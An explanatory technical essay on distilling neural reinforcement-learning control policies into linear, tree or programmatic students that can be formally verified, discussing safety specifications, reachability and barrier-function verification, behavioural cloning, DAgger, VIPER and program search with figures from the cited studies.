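# Distilling neural control policies into linear policies, and why imitation is an unsafe target

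## Control policies and what it means for one to be safe

A control policy is a rule that turns measurements of a physical system into commands for its motors, valves or brakes. Engineers have long written these rules as short formulas, but they increasingly train neural networks instead, which often control the system better. But a network has thousands or millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether it will ever steer the system into a dangerous state.

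In policy distillation, an engineer fits a much simpler policy (the student) to a trained neural network (the teacher). Ideally, the student is simple enough for a person to read and for a computer to prove things about. Engineers usually train the student to imitate the teacher's commands. Imitation is a questionable target when nobody has shown the teacher to be safe, because a faithful imitator also copies the teacher's mistakes. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) keep imitation but accept a student only once a computer has proved it safe. In *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, Shi, He and colleagues (2024) present Aegis, which adjusts a linear policy by reward because the network may be unsafe. Both papers start from the same kind of control problem.

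### The control loop

The standard small example is the inverted pendulum, a rod hinged at its lower end that falls over unless something keeps correcting it. Shi and colleagues use it as a model of a Segway, with the rider and steering column as the rod and the motorised wheels underneath. Its state consists of the angle η from upright and the angular velocity ω. The policy takes η and ω as input and issues a command u. The physics of the system, called the dynamics, then determines the next state, which becomes the policy's next input. Because each command affects what the policy receives next, the system and its policy have to be analysed together, as a closed loop.

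Digital controllers do this in ticks. The policy issues a command, the hardware holds it constant for a short interval Δt, and then the policy issues another. If f(s, u) is the rate at which the state s changes under the command u, the next state is approximately

s' = s + f(s, u)Δt

This is Euler's method, and Zhu and colleagues simulate with Δt = 0.01 seconds. A pendulum at 20° that is swinging outward at 20° per second will be at 20.2° one step later. The motor cannot prevent this, because it changes the angular velocity, which affects the angle only on the following step. Euler steps can track the true motion poorly when f is strongly nonlinear, as the same paper notes in a footnote, so a safety proof built on them applies to the model and not necessarily to the real system.

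A *neural policy* is a neural network that maps the state to a command. One of the pendulum networks in Zhu and colleagues' experiments has two hidden layers, of 240 and 200 units, and about 49,000 adjustable numbers.

A *linear policy* computes a weighted sum of the state variables, u = −Kx, where x is the state as a column of numbers and K holds the weights. Some versions add a constant. For the pendulum, K has only two weights. Zhu and colleagues fitted the linear policy u = −12.05η − 5.87ω to a pendulum network. It is easy to see from the formula that if the rod leans right and is still moving right, both terms are negative and the command pushes hard to the left.

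A *programmatic policy*, also called a symbolic policy, is a short program. It usually consists of a few linear formulas, with if-then conditions that determine where each one applies. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) uses piecewise linear policies of this type.

### Where the system may start and where it must never go

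A safety specification consists of a set of allowed starting states and a set of unsafe states. For the Segway version of the pendulum, the starting set contains every state with an angle of at most 20° and an angular velocity of at most 20° per second, in either direction. A state is unsafe once the angle reaches 30° or the angular velocity reaches 30° per second.

Whether a network counts as safe depends on where these limits are set. Zhu and colleagues first set the limit at 90°, the point at which the pendulum has fallen over, and their network caused no problems in simulation. They then tightened the limit to 30°, as one would for a vehicle that must not swing about. In 1,000 simulations of 5,000 steps each under the new limits, the pendulum entered the unsafe region 41 times.

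A state can be within the limits even though the system can no longer avoid breaking them. For example, a pendulum at 29.9° moving outward at 29° per second breaks neither limit, but one step of 0.01 seconds later it is at 30.19°, whatever the motor does. Safety proofs therefore use a smaller region, called an inductive invariant, which contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and which the system cannot leave once inside.

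### Reward, stability and safety

Engineers usually train neural policies by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. A reward function r(s, u) assigns a number to each state and command, and the number is high when the system is behaving well (for example, when the rod is near upright and the motor is not straining). The training algorithm runs the policy, adds up the rewards along the run as R = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, uₜ), and adjusts the network's weights slightly to raise the expected value of R. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Zhu et al. and Shi et al. both trained their networks with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a common algorithm for commands that vary continuously.

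Because the expected value is an average, a policy can score well on it and still fail on some runs. Suppose one policy earns 100 points on every run, and another earns 110 on 96 runs out of 100 and nothing on the other four, because the pendulum falls. The second averages 105.6, so reinforcement learning would select it. A heavier penalty for falling would reverse the order in this case, but a high average would still not guarantee that every run is safe.

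In practice, penalties have not been enough to make policies safe. Anderson and colleagues trained DDPG with a reward that penalised safety violations, and it still violated safety in 8 of their 10 test problems. So did constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm designed to respect safety limits during learning. Those counts come from training, when the policy is still exploring, so they overstate the danger of a finished policy. But finished policies also fail. The eight trained networks that Shi and colleagues tested each broke their specifications in between 7 and 182 of 1,000 runs, with an average of 79.

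Stability is different from safety. A closed loop is stable if the state settles at its target, here upright and motionless. Shi and colleagues use "stability" to mean the number of time steps a system needs to reach a steady state. A policy is safe if no run from any allowed start ever enters an unsafe state. In symbols, sₜ lies outside the unsafe set for every s₀ in the starting set and every time t. Anderson and colleagues add that this must hold under the worst possible behaviour of the environment. They take all the states the system could reach in one step, in two steps and so on, and call the policy safe only if none of them is unsafe.

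It is tempting to assume that a stable system is a safe one, since it is always on its way home. A two-variable example shows why this is wrong. If the dynamics are linear, f(x, u) = Ax + Bu, and the policy is u = −Kx, then the update collapses into multiplication by a single matrix, x' = Mx with M = I + (A − BK)Δt. Suppose this closed-loop matrix is

M = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]]

Both eigenvalues are 0.5. Since they are smaller than 1 in size, every starting state shrinks to zero eventually, and the system is stable. Now let the safe region be the box in which both variables lie between −2 and 2, and start at (1, 1), well inside it:

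| Step | First variable | Second variable | Inside the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | no |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.25 | no |
| 3 | 1.625 | 0.125 | yes |
| 4 | 1.0625 | 0.0625 | yes |

The state leaves the box at once, stays out for two steps and then comes back for good. This happens because the 2 in the top right corner feeds the second variable into the first. After t steps the first variable equals 0.5ᵗ(1 + 4t). The factor 0.5ᵗ eventually shrinks it towards zero, but on the first step 1 + 4t grows by more than the halving removes. If the box marked the edges of a road, the car would have left the road before the eigenvalues, which only guarantee eventual decay, brought the state back.

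The same matrix is safe for a smaller starting set. If both variables start between −0.75 and 0.75, the first never exceeds 1.875. Safety therefore depends on the policy, the dynamics and both sets in the specification. It does not imply stability, since a pendulum that rocks back and forth without ever settling is still safe if it never passes 10°.

Zhu and colleagues observed that policies from the linear-quadratic regulator, a textbook method for computing linear policies that stabilise a system, can regularly violate safety constraints because the method doesn't take into account which states are unsafe.

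### What simulation can and cannot establish

The obvious way to check a policy is to run it many times and look for failures. One failure proves that the policy is unsafe, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it is safe.

In 7 of the 15 control problems that Zhu and colleagues studied, the network never failed in 1,000 runs. If the runs are independent random draws, that result is still consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. Shi and colleagues' network for a platoon of four cars failed in 7 of 1,000 runs, so a test of only 100 runs would have had about an even chance of finding no failures.

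More runs would give more precise statistics, but they wouldn't prove the policy safe. The set of starting states is continuous, so any finite sample leaves out almost all of it, perhaps including a small region of unsafe starts. Each run also covers a limited time. Five thousand steps of 0.01 seconds last 50 seconds, but a slow drift might take two minutes to reach the limit. A safety claim covers all starting states and unlimited time, so proving it requires reasoning about whole sets of states at once.

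### Verifying the network directly

Such arguments exist for neural networks, which raises the question of why anyone would use a simpler policy instead of proving the network safe. The standard technique is reachability analysis, which *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) explains plainly. A reachability tool starts from the whole starting set, computes a region containing every state the system could be in one step later, repeats this from the new region, and checks each region against the unsafe set. The exact regions are too complicated to compute, so the tool uses simpler, larger ones. If none of these overlaps the unsafe set, the system is safe for that many steps. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist of states that the system can never reach.

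This is hard for two reasons. First, a typical unit in the network outputs zero when its input is negative and passes a positive input through unchanged, so when the input could have either sign, the tool must use a looser bound or split the problem into two cases. With 440 such units, there could in principle be 2 to the power 440 cases. Second, the slack in the first region becomes part of the input to the second step, where it grows. After enough steps, the computed region may be so large that it includes unsafe states even if the real system never reaches them.

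Zhu and colleagues found the leading verifiers of 2019 "ineffective" for neural controllers in systems with complex dynamics over an unlimited time horizon. A year later, Anderson and colleagues reported that state-of-the-art tools could not verify any of the networks from their test problems within half an hour. They needed a proof after every round of training, so even half an hour per proof would have been a problem.

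The tools have improved a great deal in the six or seven years since. In the field's annual contest, each task consists of a network, a property of its outputs over some set of inputs, and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools, with α,β-CROWN in first place, and still describe neural network verification as an open problem. A proof about a network alone is also not enough to show that a controller is safe, because it leaves out the dynamics of the system it controls.

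*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) tests a closed-loop verifier, CLIPPER, on 12 standard problems with 2 to 12 state variables and horizons of 10 to 50 steps. Eight of the 12 specifications are true, and CLIPPER proved six of them. It took half a second on an adaptive cruise control problem with six state variables, but over 14 minutes on a navigation problem with only four. Neither CLIPPER nor any of the five other tools tested could certify the quadrotor or the spacecraft docking problem. The paper says scalability is still "the central obstacle". A certificate for 50 steps also doesn't guarantee safety at step 51. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug delivery system, describes the finite horizon as a fundamental limit of tools that work this way, because the approximation errors compound.

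Proving that a policy stays safe for unlimited time requires a different kind of proof, which by 2026 is also feasible for some networks. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this with a barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive inside a safe region and zero on its edge. The verifier has to confirm that, everywhere in the region, h never falls at a rate faster than αh for some fixed positive α. Near the edge h is almost zero, so it can hardly fall at all, and the state cannot cross. The proof requires checking only this one inequality over the region, without following the system forward in time. The verifier cuts the region into small boxes and checks tens of thousands of them in parallel on a graphics processor.

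However, someone has to supply h. Li and colleagues describe training it together with the controller so that the two fit each other, but even then the verifier may run out of time without reaching a result. A network trained only for reward does not come with such a function. The judgment of 2019 and 2020 is therefore out of date for a small system over a short horizon, where direct verification can take less than a second. It still largely holds for a network that arrives already trained, without a certificate, and has to run indefinitely.

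## Why a linear policy can stand in for a neural one

Once an engineer has fitted a simpler policy to a network and proved the policy safe, the policy can replace the network, or run beside it and take over when the network's command looks dangerous. A linear policy suits both uses because it has few coefficients.

A linear policy takes much less computation to run than a neural one. The pendulum network described earlier performs about 48,700 multiplications for every command (2 × 240 in the first layer, 240 × 200 in the second and 200 at the output), while a linear policy for the same pendulum performs two. Shi and colleagues cite speed as one reason for building Aegis on linear policies, since even a small delay in a command can be dangerous in a safety-critical system.

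A linear policy is also easier to prove safe. Polynomial equations of motion stay polynomial when an engineer substitutes a linear formula for the command, and efficient solvers exist for polynomial inequalities. Zhu and colleagues rely on this, replacing any non-polynomial terms in the pendulum's equations with polynomial approximations. If the equations of motion are linear, the closed loop can be written as one matrix, as in the example with the box.

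The remaining advantage is that people can read it.

### Reading the pendulum policy

Zhu and colleagues' pendulum policy, u = −12.05η − 5.87ω, pushes against the lean with a strength of 12.05 per unit of angle and against the swing with a strength of 5.87 per unit of angular velocity. The first coefficient is about twice the second, so one degree of lean produces about as much push as two degrees per second of swing.

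Suppose the rod leans 10° to the right and is already swinging back at about 20.5° per second. The two terms cancel, and the motor does nothing. If the rod is swinging back more slowly, the policy keeps pushing it left, and if it is swinging back faster, the policy pushes right to brake it before it overshoots. Control engineers call this proportional-derivative control. The formula has no constant, so the command is zero when the rod is upright and still, and a lean to the left gets the opposite command from a mirrored lean to the right.

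But the two coefficients alone don't determine whether the pushes are strong enough, which also depends on the rod's mass and length and on the limits it has to respect. Zhu and colleagues proved this policy safe for a limit of 90°, and had to synthesise a new one when they tightened the limit to 30°. The sizes of the coefficients also depend on the units. With the angle in radians and the velocity in degrees per second, their ratio would change from 12.05:5.87 to about 690:5.87, but the policy would behave exactly as before.

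Even the signs of the coefficients can mislead someone who has a policy's formula but not the model of the system it controls. Shi and colleagues' final policy for their pendulum is roughly u = −1.91η + 0.99ω. By the reading above, it would push a rod that is swinging right even further to the right. But in the model they fitted to their pendulum, η changes at the rate 1.90η − ω + u, so a positive ω pulls η down, and the policy cancels the other two terms almost exactly.

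The formula describes the student and only approximates the teacher. Zhu and colleagues suggest using it to interpret how the network works, which is reasonable as a rough guide. They also warn that a safety proof for the program does not carry over to the network, because the network may behave in ways the program doesn't capture.

### Whether safety needs less expressive power than performance

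A class of policies is more expressive if it can represent more kinds of behaviour. Linear policies are much less expressive than neural networks, but Zhu and colleagues hypothesise that a linear policy can be expressive enough to keep a system safe even where it can't match the network's performance.

This is plausible because a policy that performs well has to choose something close to the best command in every state, while a safe policy can choose any command that keeps the system inside a safe region, and most states have many of those. When the rod is nearly upright, for example, a weak push and a fairly strong one both leave it far from 30°. Fewer commands are safe when the system is close to its limits, so I expect the hypothesis to hold less often as the specification gets tighter.

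In support of this claim, Zhu and colleagues cite *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017). In that paper, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues trained linear policies for simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that many reinforcement learning researchers use for testing. They modified the task for a two-legged walker so that it began some runs lying on the ground. The linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient than that of more expressive policies. Shi and colleagues also cite this paper in support of linear policies.

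This is thin evidence for a claim about safety. Getting up off the floor is different from never falling, and the experiment defined no set of unsafe states and included no proof. The best policy in it took a weighted sum of 500 sine waves, each computed from a random combination of the state variables, and scored higher than the fully connected neural network. Rajeswaran and colleagues also pushed the robots during some runs and judged policies of this sine-wave type more robust. Recovering from a push is closer to safety than walking speed is, so extra expressiveness may help with safety too.

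The paper's main result is that linear policies did nearly as well as networks on most of the standard tasks, where the robots start upright. A year later, *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) reported much better linear policies for some of the same robots. Its method nudges the coefficients in random directions and moves them towards the directions that earn more reward.

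| Robot | Network | Linear policy (2017) | Best linear policy (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 131 | 366 | 365 |
| Hopper | 3,668 | 3,651 | 3,909 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,800 | 4,149 | 6,722 |
| Walker | 5,594 | 5,234 | 11,389 |
| Ant | 5,007 | 4,607 | 5,146 |
| Humanoid | 6,482 | 6,440 | 11,600 |

The numbers are average rewards. The network scores are public results that the 2017 paper used for comparison, and the 2018 scores are the best over many settings. The walker's reward more than doubled between 2017 and 2018 although the policy was still linear, so the earlier score was limited by the training method rather than by linearity. This weakens the idea that linear policies can stand but not walk, but it doesn't directly overturn the 2017 experiment, because Mania and colleagues did not test walkers that start on the ground.

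However, the humanoid earns 5 points for every step on which it has not fallen, so it can collect almost 5,000 points by standing still for 1,000 steps. Staying upright could therefore account for most of the 2017 humanoid scores. When Mania and colleagues left this bonus in during training, their search found policies that stood still, and they had to subtract it to get the robots to walk. This arguably supports the hypothesis better than the experiment that Zhu and colleagues cite, since it suggests that avoiding falls is easier for a linear policy to learn than walking.

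The search also did not find good linear policies reliably. Over 100 random seeds, it succeeded in about 70 per cent of runs on most tasks but only 20 per cent on the walker. Some of the humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. Neural networks also did clearly better on the half-cheetah. One trained with soft actor-critic, another reinforcement learning algorithm, scored about 11,500 after ten million steps, compared with 5,024 for the linear policy. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds that success on these benchmarks seems to depend more on exploiting approximations in the simulator than on learning a reasonable way to walk.

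A method can fail to find a good linear policy even when one exists. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020) used a similar search to train linear policies to imitate expert behaviour. The policies did reasonably well on several MuJoCo tasks but were not competitive on the ant and the humanoid within a reasonable training time.

None of these experiments tested safety as a specification defines it, but Zhu and colleagues' own study did, on 15 control systems. In 11 of them, a single linear formula, a weighted sum of the state variables, was provably safe (in the model) from every allowed starting state. Seven of these may have been easy, since the network never failed in simulation either. In the other four (self-driving, lane keeping, an eight-car platoon and an 18-variable oscillator), the networks were far larger than the formula but failed in 36 to 371 of 1,000 runs.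 These results are good evidence that the hypothesis holds for many specifications, although nothing guarantees that a safe linear policy exists for a new one.

### What simplicity costs

The price is usually speed. Zhu and colleagues counted how many steps each system took, on average, to reach a steady state. They compared the program running alone with the network running under the program's supervision:

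| System | Supervised network | Program alone | Ratio | Linear formulas in program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC motor | 11.9 | 12.2 | 1.03 | 1 |
| Pendulum (23° limit) | 44.2 | 58.6 | 1.33 | 3 |
| Lane keeping | 375.3 | 643.5 | 1.71 | 1 |
| Data centre cooling | 14.6 | 40.1 | 2.75 | 1 |
| CartPole | 681.3 | 1,912.6 | 2.81 | 4 |
| Self-driving | 145.9 | 513.6 | 3.52 | 1 |

The program was slower in all 15 systems, taking a median of about 1.4 times as long. It took 19 seconds instead of 7 for CartPole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, but the difference hardly matters for the DC motor.

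Some of this gap may come from the fitting rather than the linear form. The search that produced these programs scored them on resemblance to the network and on avoiding unsafe states, but not directly on how fast they settled. The walker's scores show that a better search can find a much better policy of the same form.

Shi and colleagues found a similar gap across their eight systems. The networks averaged 13.3 steps and the linear policies 25.1. When the linear policy only supervised the network, the average was 23.6, so the combination lost most of the network's advantage. They conclude that the network is still needed for performance and that the linear policy's role is to keep it safe.

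### When one formula is not enough

If a linear policy has no constant term, doubling the state doubles the command. Many physical systems are nonlinear, and a linear policy that works near the target may not be provably safe farther away.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with the Duffing oscillator, which is like a weight on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. Its position x and velocity y follow

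ẋ = y

ẏ = −0.6y − x − x³ + u

The stiffening term x³ is a quarter as large as x at x = 0.5, but more than six times as large at x = 2.5. The system can start anywhere with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2, and both variables must always stay between −5 and 5.

The method first found the policy u = 0.39x − 1.41y. Substituting it into the second equation gives ẏ = −2.01y − 0.61x − x³, so the policy mostly adds friction, while the spring still pulls the state back toward zero. The method also found an inductive invariant for this policy, but it left out some of the allowed starts, including x = 2.249, y = 2. For those starts, the method found a second policy, u = 0.88x − 2.34y, which adds more friction and has its own invariant. The finished program uses the first policy if the state is inside the first invariant. Otherwise, it checks the second invariant and uses the second policy.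 The two invariants together cover every allowed start, though neither does alone.

These conditions make the class much more expressive, because a program with enough pieces can closely approximate a complicated policy. They also make the programs harder to read. For the pendulum with a 23° limit, the program has three formulas with two coefficients each, but each of its three conditions is a fourth-degree polynomial with 13 terms. The first begins with 17533η⁴ + 13732η³ω. A person can easily understand what the program does in each region, but can't tell at a glance where the regions are.

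The conditions can be simpler than this. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) presents ProRL, which writes programs for assigning factory jobs to machines. Each condition is a weighted sum of five quantities that a factory manager would recognise, such as the share of machines that are free, and each branch picks a familiar scheduling rule, such as "shortest job first". On all 16 groups of benchmark problems in the main comparison, these programs produced shorter schedules than a neural network that chose among the same rules. With 100 jobs and 20 machines, the programs' schedules were 1.02 per cent longer than the best known ones, compared with 7.06 per cent for the network's. So a short program doesn't always perform worse than a neural network, at least when its building blocks are already good.

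Hu and colleagues also show that if each condition splits its region into parts at most c times the region's size, where c is less than 1, then the best program of depth d falls short of the best possible policy by at most a constant times cᵈ. With c = ½, each extra layer of conditions halves this bound but can also double the number of branches. They limited their programs to a depth of 4, partly because people find large programs hard to understand.

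### Measuring how readable a policy is

Claims that one policy is more readable than another often rest on intuition, because studies with human readers are expensive. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, propose a way to measure readability without such studies. They start from simulatability, which is how easily a person could work through a policy's calculations. This can mean the effort of working out one command, which they approximate by the time a computer takes to produce it, or the effort of reading the whole policy, which they approximate by its size in bytes.

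Both measures depend heavily on how the code is written. A call to a software library can hide thousands of operations in one line. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" every policy into plain Python, with each addition, multiplication and comparison written out. Without this step, policies of the same type scored almost the same even when one was many times larger than another.

They distilled existing expert networks into about 40,000 smaller policies for simple control problems, MuJoCo robots and Atari games. The students were linear policies, small neural networks and two types of decision tree. An ordinary decision tree tests one variable at a time, while an oblique tree tests weighted sums of variables, much like the conditions in ProRL.

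No type of policy was always the most readable. Trees took less time per command than networks because a computer follows only one path through a tree, but a small network could have a smaller total size than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The best compromise between readability and reward also varied by task. It was a small network for LunarLander, a spacecraft landing problem, and a tree for the video game Pong. Kohler and colleagues also cite user studies in which people found ordinary decision trees easier to understand than linear formulas.

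Simple students almost always matched their teachers on the classic control problems, but on average they fell well short on the MuJoCo robots. None reached the score that counted as solving Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 state variables. The number of state variables was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be. This matters for linear policies because even a linear formula is hard to read when it has 180 coefficients.

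The measures also correlate with how hard a policy is to verify. Kohler and colleagues gave a solver random questions about whether any state in a given region would lead one of the small networks to an action in a given range. Verification time grew steeply as the networks became larger and slower to run.

Time and size are rough substitutes for human understanding because they don't account for what the variables mean. The two pendulum formulas, −12.05η − 5.87ω and −1.91η + 0.99ω, would score almost the same on both measures, but a reader can understand the first from everyday experience and needs the model's equations to understand the second.

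## How a simple policy is fitted to a neural one

The most direct way to fit a student is behavioural cloning. An engineer runs the teacher in a simulator and records each state xᵢ the system reaches and the command uᵢ the teacher issues there. A fitting algorithm then chooses parameters that minimise the difference between the student's commands and the recorded ones. For continuous commands, the usual measure is the squared error (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*).

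For a linear student u = −Kx and n recorded pairs, the task is to find the K that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖−Kxᵢ − uᵢ‖²

This is ordinary least squares, the method for drawing a straight line through scattered points. As long as the recorded states vary in every direction, it has an exact solution:

K = −(Σᵢ uᵢxᵢᵀ)(Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹

A computer finds the best linear fit in a single calculation, whereas training a network takes many thousands of small adjustments. Engineers often add a small penalty on the size of the coefficients to stop them from growing large to fit a few odd points.

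### Why the teacher's own states are not enough

The solution depends on which states are in the sums. For example, in the one-variable system ẋ = 0.5x³ + u, the cubic term pushes x away from zero, and the push grows with distance. The teacher's commands follow u = −x − x³, which brings x back to zero from anywhere. The engineer records the teacher while x stays near zero, at x = −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Least squares gives the student u = −1.034x, which is within 0.0024 of the teacher's command at all four points.

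Then a gust pushes x to 2. The teacher would output −10 there, but the student outputs about −2.07. The cubic term adds 4, so x grows and never comes back, even though the imitation loss was almost zero.

A student can also reach unfamiliar states without a gust, through its own small errors. A slightly wrong command leads to a state that the teacher rarely visited, where the student's next command is likely to be worse, and the errors can build up. Researchers call this mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the student visits covariate shift.

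The standard remedy is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It works as follows:

1. Run the teacher, record its states and commands, and fit a first student.
2. Let the student control the system, and record the states that it reaches.
3. Compute the command that the teacher would have issued in each of those states.
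4. Add these pairs to all the earlier ones, fit a new student to the whole collection, and return to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the engineer keeps the student that does best in a separate test.

In the example, adding the two states x = −2 and x = 2 to the dataset changes the student to u = −4.95x, which now recovers from any start up to about 3.1. But it pushes almost five times as hard as the teacher when x is near zero. A straight line can't follow the teacher's curve at both x = 0.1 and x = 2, so the mix of states in the dataset determines where the student resembles the teacher.

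Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with a linear student that steered a kart in a video game. Its inputs were the 1,425 colour values of a shrunken screen image, and its teacher was a human player. With plain cloning, more training laps did not make the kart fall off the track less often, because the human's laps were very similar and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 states each.

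Their second test, on Super Mario Bros., shows the effect of missing data more clearly. The teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned player sometimes ran up against an obstacle and got stuck, because the data contained no example of what to do in that position. DAgger's later rounds included many such positions, each labelled with the planner's command.

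DAgger suits policy distillation even better than learning from a human teacher, because a network can easily label a million states. It needs a simulator, or a real system that the engineer is willing to risk crashing, because a partly trained student is in control from the second round onwards. An optional setting lets the teacher take over at random steps during the early rounds.

### How errors add up over a run

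The argument for DAgger also has a mathematical form. Let T be the number of steps in a run, and suppose each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Write J(π) for the expected total cost of a run under policy π, with π* for the teacher and π̂ for the student. Let ε be the probability that the student's action differs from the teacher's, averaged over the states that the teacher visits. For plain cloning, Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound that grows with the square of T:

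J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The bound has two factors of T because the student has T chances to make a mistake, and one early mistake can spoil all the remaining steps. With T = 1,000 and an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the bound allows an extra cost of 100. At 1 in 1,000, it allows 1,000, the largest cost possible, so it guarantees nothing. The cost does grow this fast in some problems, so no better bound holds in general.

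For DAgger, Ross and colleagues proved that at least one of the students it produces satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

Here N is the number of rounds, and ε_N is the lowest average imitation loss that any single student could achieve on the states from all N rounds. The letter u now stands for the most that one departure from the teacher's action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards, rather than for the command. O(1) is a remainder that does not grow with T. The result assumes a well-behaved loss function, unlimited data in each round, and a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

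The proof compares runs in which the student controls the first t steps and the teacher controls the rest. Moving the handover one step later can add at most u to the cost, and only if the two policies disagree at that step. Moving it from the start of the run to the end therefore adds at most u times the expected number of disagreements.

How much this helps depends on whether the teacher can recover from mistakes. If recovering from any single mistake adds 5 to J, then u = 5, and an error rate of 1 in 1,000 over 1,000 steps adds about 5 to the bound instead of 1,000. But if one wrong command can permanently topple the pendulum, u can be close to T, and the bound is quadratic again. Safety problems usually involve such unrecoverable mistakes. ε_N can also be large for a linear student, which may be unable to match the teacher in all the collected states. Both bounds are relative to the teacher's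 performance, so they guarantee little if J(π*) is high.

### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger in its basic form counts every disagreement equally, although some matter far more than others. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, address this with an algorithm called VIPER, whose students are decision trees. VIPER uses the teacher's Q-function, which many reinforcement learning algorithms produce as a by-product. Q(s, a) is the total future reward to expect if the system takes action a in state s and the teacher controls it from then on. V(s) is the same quantity for the teacher's own choice of action. VIPER gives each state the weight

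V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

which is the reward that the worst available action would lose. On a long straight road the weight is small, because the teacher could correct any steering error. At the entrance to a sharp bend it is large.

VIPER collects states as DAgger does. Before each fit, it draws a new training set from them, sampling states in proportion to their weights, and then fits a tree with a standard algorithm. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, had already made this kind of imitation account for how much each action harms performance. Bastani and colleagues' weighting removes the factor u from the bound and includes the severity of mistakes in ε_N, so a student that is accurate in the critical states has a much better guarantee. Strictly, the guarantee does not cover decision trees, because their loss function lacks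 the necessary shape.

The paper gives an example in which counting disagreements selects the wrong student. A corridor has a reward of T behind a side door near the left end and a slightly smaller one at the right end. The teacher walks left and turns at the door. A student that always walks left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the door but earns nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly as much as the teacher.

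On the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues compared the smallest trees that reached a given score, where 21 is a perfect result:

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The smaller trees are also quicker to check. For a given game state, Bastani and colleagues computed how far the inputs could change before the tree's action changed. This took under 3 seconds for the 769-node tree and 36 to 40 seconds for DAgger's tree. A verifier for neural networks took 12 to 649 seconds on four such states and timed out after an hour on a fifth. A tree for the half-cheetah robot came close to its teacher's reward (4,014 compared with 4,189) but needed 9,757 nodes, far too many for a person to read.

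The strongest proof concerns a simplified Pong in which the player faces a wall. The neural teacher and a 31-node tree distilled from it both achieved perfect scores in simulation, but a solver found a starting position from which the tree's paddle oscillated and could miss the ball. The teacher did not fail from that position, so distillation introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues added one node to the tree, and the solver then proved that the new tree never loses as long as the ball starts in the upper half of the screen with a vertical speed above a set minimum.

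The results for CartPole are more limited. A three-node tree provably kept the pole up for ten time steps, but only in a linear approximation of the system and from starts very close to upright. Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove stability, but neither the network nor the tree fitted to it was stable, because the reward required only that the pole stay up. So they switched to a different teacher, a control algorithm with its own stability guarantee. The tree fitted to that teacher was provably stable for states within 0.03 of the target.

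### Searching for a program near the network

Fitting a longer program is harder than fitting a linear formula or a tree, because the algorithm has to choose the program's structure as well as its numbers. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) introduces Neurally Directed Program Search, which uses a neural network to guide that choice. The main test was in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, where the policy takes 29 sensor readings as input and outputs steering and acceleration.

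A person first writes a sketch, which is a grammar for the programs to consider. For the car, the sketch allowed if-then conditions that choose between controllers of a standard engineering type, whose commands depend on the current error, its recent sum and its latest change. The search measures how far a program e is from the network e_N by

d(e_N, e) = Σₕ ‖e(h) − e_N(h)‖

where each h is a short history of sensor readings. It starts with histories from one lap driven by the network. It builds a pool of programs that resemble the network and begins with the one that earns the most reward in simulation. In each round, it tries programs with a similar structure, tunes their numbers, and keeps the one closest to the network. That program drives a lap, and the search adds the new histories, labelled with the network's commands, much as DAgger does. It stops when the reward no longer improves.

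Verma and colleagues also ran the search with parts of the method removed, and allowed each search twelve hours:

| Driver | Lap time, CG-Speedway-1 | Lap time, Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program, full method | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program without if-then conditions | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program found without the network | 2:07.09 | none |
| Program without the added histories | none | none |

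The program was 13 per cent slower than the network on the easier track and 45 per cent slower on Aalborg. The search without added histories never produced a program that finished a lap. This was covariate shift again, since a program had no data to guide it once it left the network's path. The conditions made almost no difference on the easier track and saved about six seconds on Aalborg.

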